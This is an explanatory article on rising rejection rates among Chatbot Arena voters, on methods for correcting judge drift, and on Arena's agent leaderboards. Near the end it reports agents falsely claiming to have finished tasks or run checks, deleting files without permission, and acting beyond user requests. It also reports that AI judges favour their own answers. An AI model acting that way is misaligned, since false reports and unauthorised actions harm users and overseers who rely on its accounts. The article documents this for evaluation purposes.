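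The monthly figure is a poor guide to change over long periods. Chen and colleagues also estimated a separate level for each month, and by August 2024 the rejection rate for the same pairs was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023. A steady rise of 1.71 points a month would have added about 25. The linear estimate is steeper partly because 92% of the votes came from 2024, when the rate rose faster than in 2023. The paper's annual rate of about 21 points is therefore a poor summary of the whole period.

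The additional rejections replaced decisive votes, those that picked one of the two answers, while the share of ties hardly changed. To see whether voters' preferences had changed too, Chen and colleagues looked at decisive votes on pairs of models at least 20 rating points apart. The stronger model won about two thirds of them. From January to mid-August 2024, that share had no upward or downward trend (the 95% interval for its total change was −1.9 to +1.9 points), while the rejection rate rose by about 14 points.

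In this period, voters became much less willing to accept either answer but preferred the stronger model about as often as before. This fits the theory that relative verdicts drift less than absolute ones, and it counts against the idea that voters had merely become careless.

Relative verdicts were stable only from late 2023. The stronger model's share fell during the first months, at one point to 9.4 percentage points below its May 2023 level. From December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. A fall from 72% to 67%, for example, would reduce a model's lead by about 40 rating points. The cause of the early fall is unclear because the early data contain few votes and few models. The average can also hide changes in individual pairs if some leads grew while others shrank.

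Arena counts a rejection as half a win for each model, so a rise of this size could still shrink the leads between models. In a pair with average vote shares, a model that wins 66.5% of the decisive votes leads by about 83 points when rejections make up 10% of all votes. If rejections rise to 24% at the expense of decisive votes, and the model still wins 66.5% of the decisive votes that remain, its lead falls to about 65 points.

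### The same voters and new arrivals

A changing pool of voters, with enthusiasts voting first and sceptics arriving later, can't easily explain the rise in the rejection rate. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by following individual voters through anonymised identifiers. Among 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, the rejection rate rose by 1.90 points a month when the researchers compared each identifier only with itself and allowed for differences between pairs.

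They also found 3,437 cases in which votes on the same pair under one identifier were more than a month apart, and estimated a rise of 2.30 points a month from them. This estimate is less precise because it rests on only 11,642 votes, but its 95% interval of about 1.0 to 3.6 excludes zero.

Voters who joined later also arrived with higher standards. Chen and colleagues looked only at each identifier's first recorded vote and found that rejections of the same pair rose by 1.25 points per month. If these voters really were new, they couldn't have learned their standards from earlier votes on Arena, but they may have already used better AI systems elsewhere.

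The identifiers follow network addresses, not people, which weakens both findings. People in an office or a university may share an address, so the verdicts from that address can become harsher because different people are voting. A regular voter who gets a new address will also look like a newcomer. Shared addresses should be most common among the busiest identifiers, but leaving out the most active 1% reduced the rise within identifiers only from 1.90 to 1.83 points. No similar check shows how many apparent newcomers had voted before.

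Voters with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to reject a pair than less experienced voters in the same month. Experience may have made them harsher, or demanding people may have been more likely to keep voting. But experience on Arena can't explain the whole rise within identifiers. When Chen and colleagues controlled for the number of earlier votes, the rise was still 1.50 points per month.

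Voters showed no sign of judging a pair more harshly after seeing a strong model. Arena chose the models, so voters couldn't choose to see a strong one first. When the better model in the previous battle was 100 rating points stronger, voters were 0.11 percentage points less likely to reject the next pair, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimate is precise enough that, even after a model 400 rating points stronger, a rise of 0.3 percentage points or more is unlikely.

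This is compatible with the laboratory results on brightness and synthetic speech, in which participants shifted their judgments within one session. Those participants judged many similar items in a row, whereas an Arena voter's previous battle may have been days earlier and on a different topic. But if better AI did make voters harsher, more than the last pair they saw must have influenced them.

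### The treadmill

The models on Arena improved greatly while voters became harsher. The models' average rating in each month's battles rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024, yet the share of all battles in which voters rejected both answers went from 19.4% to 20.6%. Chen and colleagues compare this to a treadmill, on which models have to keep improving just to get the same verdicts.

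Chen and colleagues report that a model from the August 2024 battles would have an expected score of about 78% against one from May 2023. The usual rating formula gives about 80% for the average lead of 245 points. The figures differ because, according to the paper's appendix, they calculated an expected score for every possible match between a model appearance in August 2024 and one in May 2023, then averaged the scores. This average is lower because widening an already large lead adds little to the expected score. For example, leads of 45 and 445 points average 245, but their expected scores are 56% and 93%, which average 75% rather than 80%.

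The close match between the first and last months is partly a coincidence. The monthly rejection rate ranged from 13.8% to a high of 20.6% in August 2024. The August figure also covers only two weeks, and rejections had jumped on 7 August, when daily traffic rose by almost 30%.

Even so, the rate would probably have fallen a lot if judges had kept their old standards. Subtracting the 17.8-point rise within pairs from August's 20.6% leaves about 3%, a rough estimate of how often the judges of May 2023 would have rejected the models of August 2024.

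### Harder prompts, altered models and a changing website

The same voters could have become more likely to reject a pair because they asked harder questions, companies ran the models differently, or the website changed. Chen and colleagues tested each explanation by limiting the comparison to votes it should affect less, or by adding controls. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

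| Votes compared | Rise per month, in points | Average rejection rate | Monthly rise relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 | 17.1% | 10% |
| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 | 14.7% | 9% |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 | 13.0% | 11% |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 11.9% | 10% |
| All pairs, only between changes to the page | 1.03 | 17.1% | 6% |
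| Pairs judged over at least six months | 1.10 | 12.4% | 9% |

The rise is statistically significant in every row. Several of the smaller rises come from groups of votes that had fewer rejections to begin with, and they are close to the main estimate when measured relative to each group's average. The main exception is the comparison between page changes.

Harder prompts are the most difficult alternative to rule out, because the log doesn't contain the text of prompts or answers. It has only labels such as language, length and whether the prompt involved code, plus seven tags related to difficulty. According to *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024), an AI model, Llama 3 70B, assigned these tags to more than a million prompts, based on criteria such as whether a prompt required specialist knowledge, technical accuracy or several levels of reasoning.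 The prompt "hello" got no tags, while a request to solve an integral step by step got six.

The same model tagged prompts from both years using the same criteria, so the tags should be consistent. When Chen and colleagues controlled for the tags, language, code and mathematics, the monthly rise fell only from 1.71 to 1.63 points. Also controlling for prompt length and whether there was a follow-up reduced it to 1.57. The rise appeared in each of the seven most common languages, ranging from 1.52 points in Japanese to 3.75 in Korean.

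However, the tags are a poor measure of difficulty. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* later compared Llama's labels with the combined verdicts of four stronger models. Llama had labelled as hard only 49% of the prompts that the stronger models rated hard. Controlling for the tags therefore removes only part of the effect of difficulty, and some prompts in the "easy" group were probably not easy.

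Chen and colleagues also estimated how much features missing from the log would have to matter to explain the rise. Their method compares the estimate before and after adding the recorded features, then assumes that the unrecorded ones act in a similar way. With the method's standard setting, the unrecorded features would have to be 36 times as strongly related to the passage of time as the recorded ones to remove the rise completely.

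That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the standard setting assumes that a complete description of the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes. If it could explain 10%, and unknown features were as strongly related to time as known ones, the rise would be 0.98 points a month, and it would disappear at 23%. Reaching 23% would require rejection rates to vary between prompts with a standard deviation of about 18 points. This is conceivable, since both models fail on some questions and hardly any model fails on others. But the unknown features would also need to have shifted towards harder questions over time.

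Arena's prompts seem to have become harder after the study period. Li and colleagues classified about 20% of the prompts up to spring 2024 as hard, while LMArena reported 37% in mid-2025. LMArena had switched to a classifier that recognises more hard prompts, but based on its measured accuracy, the switch would account for only about four percentage points of the increase.

Repeated prompts could help settle the question, and the log marks the most common ones, which are mostly greetings. Among these, the estimated rise was 1.61 points a month, close to the main estimate, but the 95% interval includes zero, running from about −0.3 to 3.5. The mix of greetings could also have changed.

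A company can also run a fixed model with different settings, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in the length of the models' answers. Of the 40 models they could check, only eight, including the March and June versions of GPT-4, gave answers of stable length. Some of the changes in the other models' answer lengths may have come from new kinds of prompts. For pairs of stable models, the rise was 1.16 points a month.

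Stable answer length doesn't prove that a model was otherwise unchanged. But rejections rose for 17 of the 18 frozen models with the most votes, so changes to the models would explain the rise only if many providers had made their models worse at about the same time. Rejections also rose by 2.12 points for pairs of open-weight models, which their developers could not secretly replace, although the site could still have changed how it ran them.

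The website's programmers changed the voting page 56 times. To keep sudden jumps caused by a new layout from affecting their estimate, Chen and colleagues measured the rise only within the periods between changes, and found 1.03 points a month. When they divided the data only at the eleven largest changes, they found 2.61. Both estimates show a rise, but its size depends a good deal on how finely one divides the data. Jumps at the eleven changes averaged 1.6 points in either direction, no more than at 36 dates chosen for comparison.

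### What the votes leave open

The evidence that voters became harsher is strong, but Chen and colleagues can't tell why from the votes. People may have raised their acceptance threshold or read more closely, and only closer reading would make them better judges of quality.

Their preferred explanation is that people judge AI against the average of what they have experienced, as in adaptation-level theory. However, the log doesn't record what voters used outside Arena. The average rating of Arena's models also rose almost in a straight line over time (correlation .99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months, such as public scepticism about AI or knowledge of its typical mistakes, would fit the data equally well.

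Sudden changes fit the theory less well. Rejections fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo arrived in April 2024 but jumped by about 5 when GPT-4o arrived in May, although each was the top-rated model at the time. On 7 August they jumped by 8.7 points as traffic surged. Standards based on months of experience shouldn't change that much in a day, so the surge may have brought different visitors or different prompts. Excluding that last week, rejections rose by 1.56 points a month overall.

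Few pairs stayed on the site long enough to show a long trend directly, so the long-term rise is mostly estimated by linking shorter comparisons between overlapping pairs. Half of the votes came from pairs with about two months of votes or less. Pairs with at least six months of votes supplied only 34,585 votes, under 3% of the total, and were mostly open models from 2023. Their rejection rate rose by 1.10 points a month, which is less than the main estimate, but not much less in proportion to their lower average rate.

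Arena's voters also chose to spend their time comparing chatbots. They may follow new models more closely than most people, so their standards could rise faster than the general public's.

### Rejections since August 2024

The study's data end in August 2024, just before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) presents later Arena figures for battles between the top 25 models. Voters rejected both answers in about 17–20% of these battles before reasoning models, about 12% after o1, and about 9% in the latest period. The rate for expert software questions fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

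Rejections of leading models fell overall, so any rise in voters' standards did not cancel out the models' improvement. Gostev still thought voters' expectations had shifted, and used this to explain temporary rises in rejections in some categories. The models in the top 25 kept changing, so the overall fall doesn't show whether voters stopped becoming harsher. Their standards may have levelled off, or kept rising while the models improved even faster.

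## Measuring and correcting judge drift

Examination boards had to deal with judge drift long before anyone rated a chatbot. An examiner who gives an essay 14 marks in the first week of marking might give it 12 in the third. A board that awards grades every summer also needs a mark of 14 to represent the same standard each year.

Exam boards catch changes within a marking season by mixing in scripts that senior examiners have already marked. Examiners don't know which scripts these are, so if one examiner's marks move away from the agreed ones, that examiner has become stricter or more generous. To compare years, boards can give old scripts to new examiners without showing them the old marks. Suppose 200 essays averaged 12.4 out of 20 last summer, and this summer's examiners give them an average of 11.8. The essays are the same, so the new examiners are about 0.6 marks stricter.

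Statisticians can also estimate each examiner's severity from ordinary marking, usually with a many-facet Rasch model. In its simplest form, the chance $P$ that a script passes is

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - \delta - \lambda$$

where $\theta$ is the candidate's ability, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the task and $\lambda$ is the severity of the examiner. If ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, an examiner of average severity ($\lambda = 0$) passes the script 73% of the time, and one with a severity of 0.5 passes it 62% of the time. Examiners need to mark some of the same scripts, because otherwise a strict examiner looks just like an average one who received weak scripts. Such differences can be large even among professionals, as they were among Freitag and colleagues' translators.

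However, this model compares examiners only with one another. If they all become stricter by 0.5, the marks are the same as if every candidate had become weaker by 0.5. Researchers can tell which happened by having the examiners mark last year's essays, whose quality hasn't changed. They can use frozen models in the same way on Chatbot Arena.

### Re-anchoring with frozen models

Chen and colleagues, who had found that Arena's voters rejected the same pairs of frozen models more often each month, tested whether other frozen models could correct for this. They call the method re-anchoring. For any one model, it works like this:

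1. Set aside every pair that includes the model.
2. Use the remaining frozen pairs to estimate how far the rejection rate in each month differs from its starting level, comparing each pair only with itself.
3. Subtract that month's shift from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.
4. Check whether the model's adjusted rejection rate still rises or falls.

The first step matters because, if votes on the model helped set the correction, the correction would hide part of any real decline in the model.

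Chen and colleagues did this for the 18 frozen models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of them, by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month across all 18. A company that tracked only its own model would have concluded that the model was getting worse. The correction removed about 86% of the average rise, leaving 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a significant downward trend. Chance alone would produce about one significant trend in 18 tests, so a few of these models may really have changed or received unusual prompts.

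Re-anchoring removes anything that affected all the frozen pairs equally, such as harder prompts or a new page layout. This is useful to someone who only wants to know whether a particular model has changed. But it also means a successful correction isn't evidence that the judges caused the shift.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a website keeps a set of frozen reference pairs. Voters reject both answers 15% of the time in January and 23% in July, a rise of 8 percentage points. Voters also compare three other models, A, B and C, with the same frozen opponents.

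| | January | July | July, minus the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference pairs | 15% | 23% | 15% |
| Model A, frozen | 12% | 21% | 13% |
| Model B, updated in spring | 12% | 26% | 18% |
| Model C, released in July | – | 14% | 6% |

After the correction, only one point of model A's large rise in rejections remains, and that could be chance. Model B's rejections rose 6 points more than those of the reference pairs, so its developer should check the spring update. By January's standards, voters would have rejected model C's pairs only about half as often as model A's, even though model C's July rate (14%) is higher than model A's January rate (12%).

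The correction can be no more precise than the estimate of the shift from the reference votes. With 5,000 reference votes in each month, the 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from about 6.5 to 9.5 points, so a one-point change in model A is within the margin of error.

Subtraction also fails for very good models. If voters rejected a model's pairs 5% of the time in July, subtracting 8 points would give −3%. The threshold model avoids this. A rise from 15% to 23% means the threshold moved up by about 0.3 standard deviations, and moving it back by the same amount turns 5% into 2.6% and model C's 14% into about 8%, instead of the 6% that subtraction gives.

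Arena's data don't settle which method is better. The rejection rate rose almost as fast for the weakest third of pairs (1.63 points a month) as for the strongest third (1.75), although voters rejected the weakest third more often overall. That supports simple subtraction for the models of 2023 and 2024. But by 2026, voters rejected both answers in only about 9% of battles between leading models, which leaves much less to subtract from.

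### Keeping the references useful

To use old models as references for measuring drift, someone has to keep running them. Arena did so partly by accident. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was still in battles in August 2024, after more than 96,000 appearances, but Singh and colleagues later found that the site had almost stopped showing most of its older models. Companies also withdraw models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 before Jones and Bergen could use it in their longer Turing test. Models with open weights are safer references because anyone can keep a copy, but they still have to be run with the same settings every time. Any outdated model also gives some visitors worse answers than a current one would.

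Old models also become less informative as standards rise. Once voters reject nearly all of a model's answers, a higher threshold hardly changes its score. The website therefore needs to introduce new reference models while the old ones are still in use. Each handover adds some error. If the estimated shift has a standard error of 0.8 points each time, a comparison across four handovers has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

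### What other remedies miss

Frozen models still answer new prompts, so a website could also hold the task constant by saving particular prompts with their answers and showing them to new judges. Chen and colleagues call this a stricter anchor. It would rule out harder questions as an explanation for changes in judgments. But the judges would be reading answers to someone else's questions, which they may care less about than their own. Some answers also go out of date. An answer about the latest phones may have been good in 2024 but be useless in 2026, so judges could mark it down without having become stricter.

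A website can also ask people which answer in a pair is better and whether each one is acceptable. On Arena, people who reject both answers never say which they preferred, so a rise in rejections also removes information from the ranking. Asking both questions would keep that information, but judgments of acceptability would still drift, so the website would need reference items to correct them.

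Known-weak baselines, such as ELIZA in the recent Turing tests, are a good check on whether judges are paying attention. They are poor at measuring drift, partly because judges already reject them so often. Judges may also change in ways the baseline doesn't reveal. In Jones and Bergen's online test, for example, practised judges became warier of GPT-4, but ELIZA's pass rate didn't reflect this.

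Training helps judges apply the same criteria and notice errors that others miss. It doesn't stop their knowledge from going out of date, as happened to the expert who took o1-Pro's informal articles for human writing. A trained group can also become stricter together, which its members won't discover by comparing their judgments with each other. And trained judges may have different preferences from those of the people who will use the system.

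Recording the date of every verdict takes almost no effort, and all the other corrections depend on it. This matters for training data as well as for leaderboards. If a developer combines "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from 2023 and 2024, similar answers may have opposite labels only because people judged them at different times. The developer can't tell from the dates alone how much the judges' standards differed.

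None of these methods shows whether judges have raised their threshold or are reading more closely. Chen and colleagues suggest testing judges with answers that contain planted errors. If judges reject more answers than they did a year ago and also find more of the planted errors, they are probably reading more closely. If they find no more errors but reject more of the sound answers, they have probably raised their threshold. Chen and colleagues also propose an experiment on the cause, in which people would use either a stronger or a weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers. They would rate answers again later to see whether the effect lasts.

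### When the drift should stay in

Correcting for drift can hide a real change in what users need. If people now use AI to write whole programs instead of just short functions, an answer that was good enough in 2023 may no longer meet their needs, in which case they are right to reject it. A company that adjusts its scores back to 2023 standards will then overestimate how happy its customers are.

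Re-anchoring can also bring back old mistakes. If voters in 2024 noticed factual errors that voters in 2023 had missed, adjusting the later verdicts to 2023 standards makes those verdicts less accurate. The researcher could instead adjust the earlier verdicts to 2024 standards. The difference between the two models would be about the same, but the scores would reflect the more careful judges.

An engineer who suspects that an update has damaged a product needs scores based on a constant standard, while a buyer who wants to know whether people are satisfied today needs scores based on current standards. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that websites publish both.

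### Arena as a business

Arena (2026) announced on 8 October that it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. According to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the company was valued at $1.7 billion in January, and tens of millions of people visit Arena each month.

Most of Arena's visitors pay nothing, but Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the company's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June. The money comes from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells AI companies and other businesses detailed analyses based on users' feedback, priced by usage. Arena presents itself as a neutral judge, but it now earns its income partly from companies whose models it ranks. This gives outsiders a reason to want access to the votes, though it isn't evidence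 that payments have changed any ranking.

The leading models on the main text leaderboard are very close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives these results for the week of 31 August to 6 September:

| Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | 1502 ± 4 | 60,103 |

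A two-point lead means that the first model should win 50.3% of its battles with the second. Arena would need roughly 120,000 votes that picked a winner between them to establish a lead that small. The tenth model was only 15 points behind the first, so the first should beat it 52% of the time.

The order had changed by 22 November, when the text leaderboard covered 427 models and over 9.2 million votes. Arena (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1503, almost the same as in September. Its stable rating shows it kept its position relative to other models, but voters could have become much harsher towards all of them without changing that rating.

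Voters can still distinguish leading models on some tasks. In the same September week, GPT-6 Astra led the web development leaderboard, where visitors judge working web pages, with 1797 points. It was 109 points ahead of the third-placed model, which corresponds to winning about 65% of battles between the two. Differences between the best models may show up too rarely in ordinary chat for voters to tell them apart.

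### Measuring agents without side-by-side votes

Arena also ranks agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as building a website. It randomly assigns a model to direct the agent in each session, records how the session goes, and compares the models' average results, without asking users to compare two agents. The first version of this leaderboard, launched earlier in 2026, combined five signals. Arena has since revised them, and in October it added an Alignment Index, which measures how well agents respect their users' intentions.

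| Measure | What decides the result | Where a changed standard can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user clicks approve or disapprove | The user's threshold |
| Praise or complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages | The user's threshold and way of talking to machines |
| Steerability | The user accepts or rejects the agent's response to a correction | The user's threshold |
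| Tool hallucination | The agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Hardly anywhere |
| Recovery from failed commands | How many further commands the agent needs | The definition of a failure |
| Alignment Index | The agent does something that counts as a violation | The definition of a violation |

The first three are absolute verdicts, because the user sees only one agent's work. Random assignment protects the ranking as long as the models are in use at the same time, since stricter users lower every model's average. But a model released later is rated only by the later users. Suppose, with invented figures again, that users approve 60% of tasks in spring and 50% in autumn for two equally good models. The older model, with half of its sessions in each season, averages 55%. The new one, with sessions only in autumn, gets 50% and looks worse.

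Arena gives recent sessions more weight, which reduces this problem. If autumn sessions counted three times as much as spring ones, the older model's average would be 52.5% and the gap would halve. Comparing the models only within the same month would remove the gap. Neither method shows whether users are becoming more satisfied, because each model is scored relative to the others.

Changes in the tasks can lower approval just as stricter users can. According to Arena, most people begin by handing over a whole job rather than asking for advice. If they hand over larger jobs as agents improve, approval could fall even if nobody has raised their threshold.

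The models that score best on these measures don't always win the most votes in chat. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) by 107 points, based on more than a million agent sessions with 69 models, but it was eighth on the text leaderboard. Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard and was seventh for coding. The two leaderboards measure different work, so both rankings could be right.

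### Definitions and automated judges

Users can approve an agent's work without knowing what it did. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a task unfinished and present it as complete. A user who doesn't notice may click "approve", and having stricter standards won't prevent this if the user doesn't check the work.

Arena introduced the Alignment Index on 8 October to catch such behaviour, with results for 27 models in 90,000 real sessions. IT之家 describes three kinds of violation: doing things the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. Version 5 of Fable had led the text leaderboard a month earlier. Arena reported that newer generations generally did better, but that even leading models deleted files without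 permission and claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

This measure doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased, but somebody must still decide what counts as a violation. Deleting a customer database without asking clearly counts, but it is less clear whether deleting a temporary file that the agent created a minute earlier does. If evaluators don't count such cases this year but do next year, the same behaviour will get a worse score. The drift will then be in the definition, where it is easier to see, provided Arena publishes each version.

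Even measures that seem technical can require judgment. Arena originally used simple rules to decide whether a command had failed because of the agent's mistake. The rules wrongly counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures, and missed some real errors. On 12 October Arena replaced them with an AI judge and changed how it calculated the score. The new method may well be more accurate, but scores from September and November don't measure quite the same thing.

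Automated judges also have biases. Arena reported in September that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than humans choose them. If a website switches its judge from one company's model to another's, the ranking could change even though the answers haven't. In July, Arena introduced AutoEval, which rates new models automatically while human votes accumulate. If such a system learns from past votes, it will, like a reward model, keep applying old standards until someone updates it.

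An automated judge has one advantage over human voters, which is that its old version can judge again, while the voters of 2023 can't return to the expectations they had then. Before switching to a new version, a website can give several thousand saved sessions to both versions and measure how their verdicts differ. The comparison won't show which version is right, so people who can check the agent's work still need to examine a sample of the cases where the two disagree.
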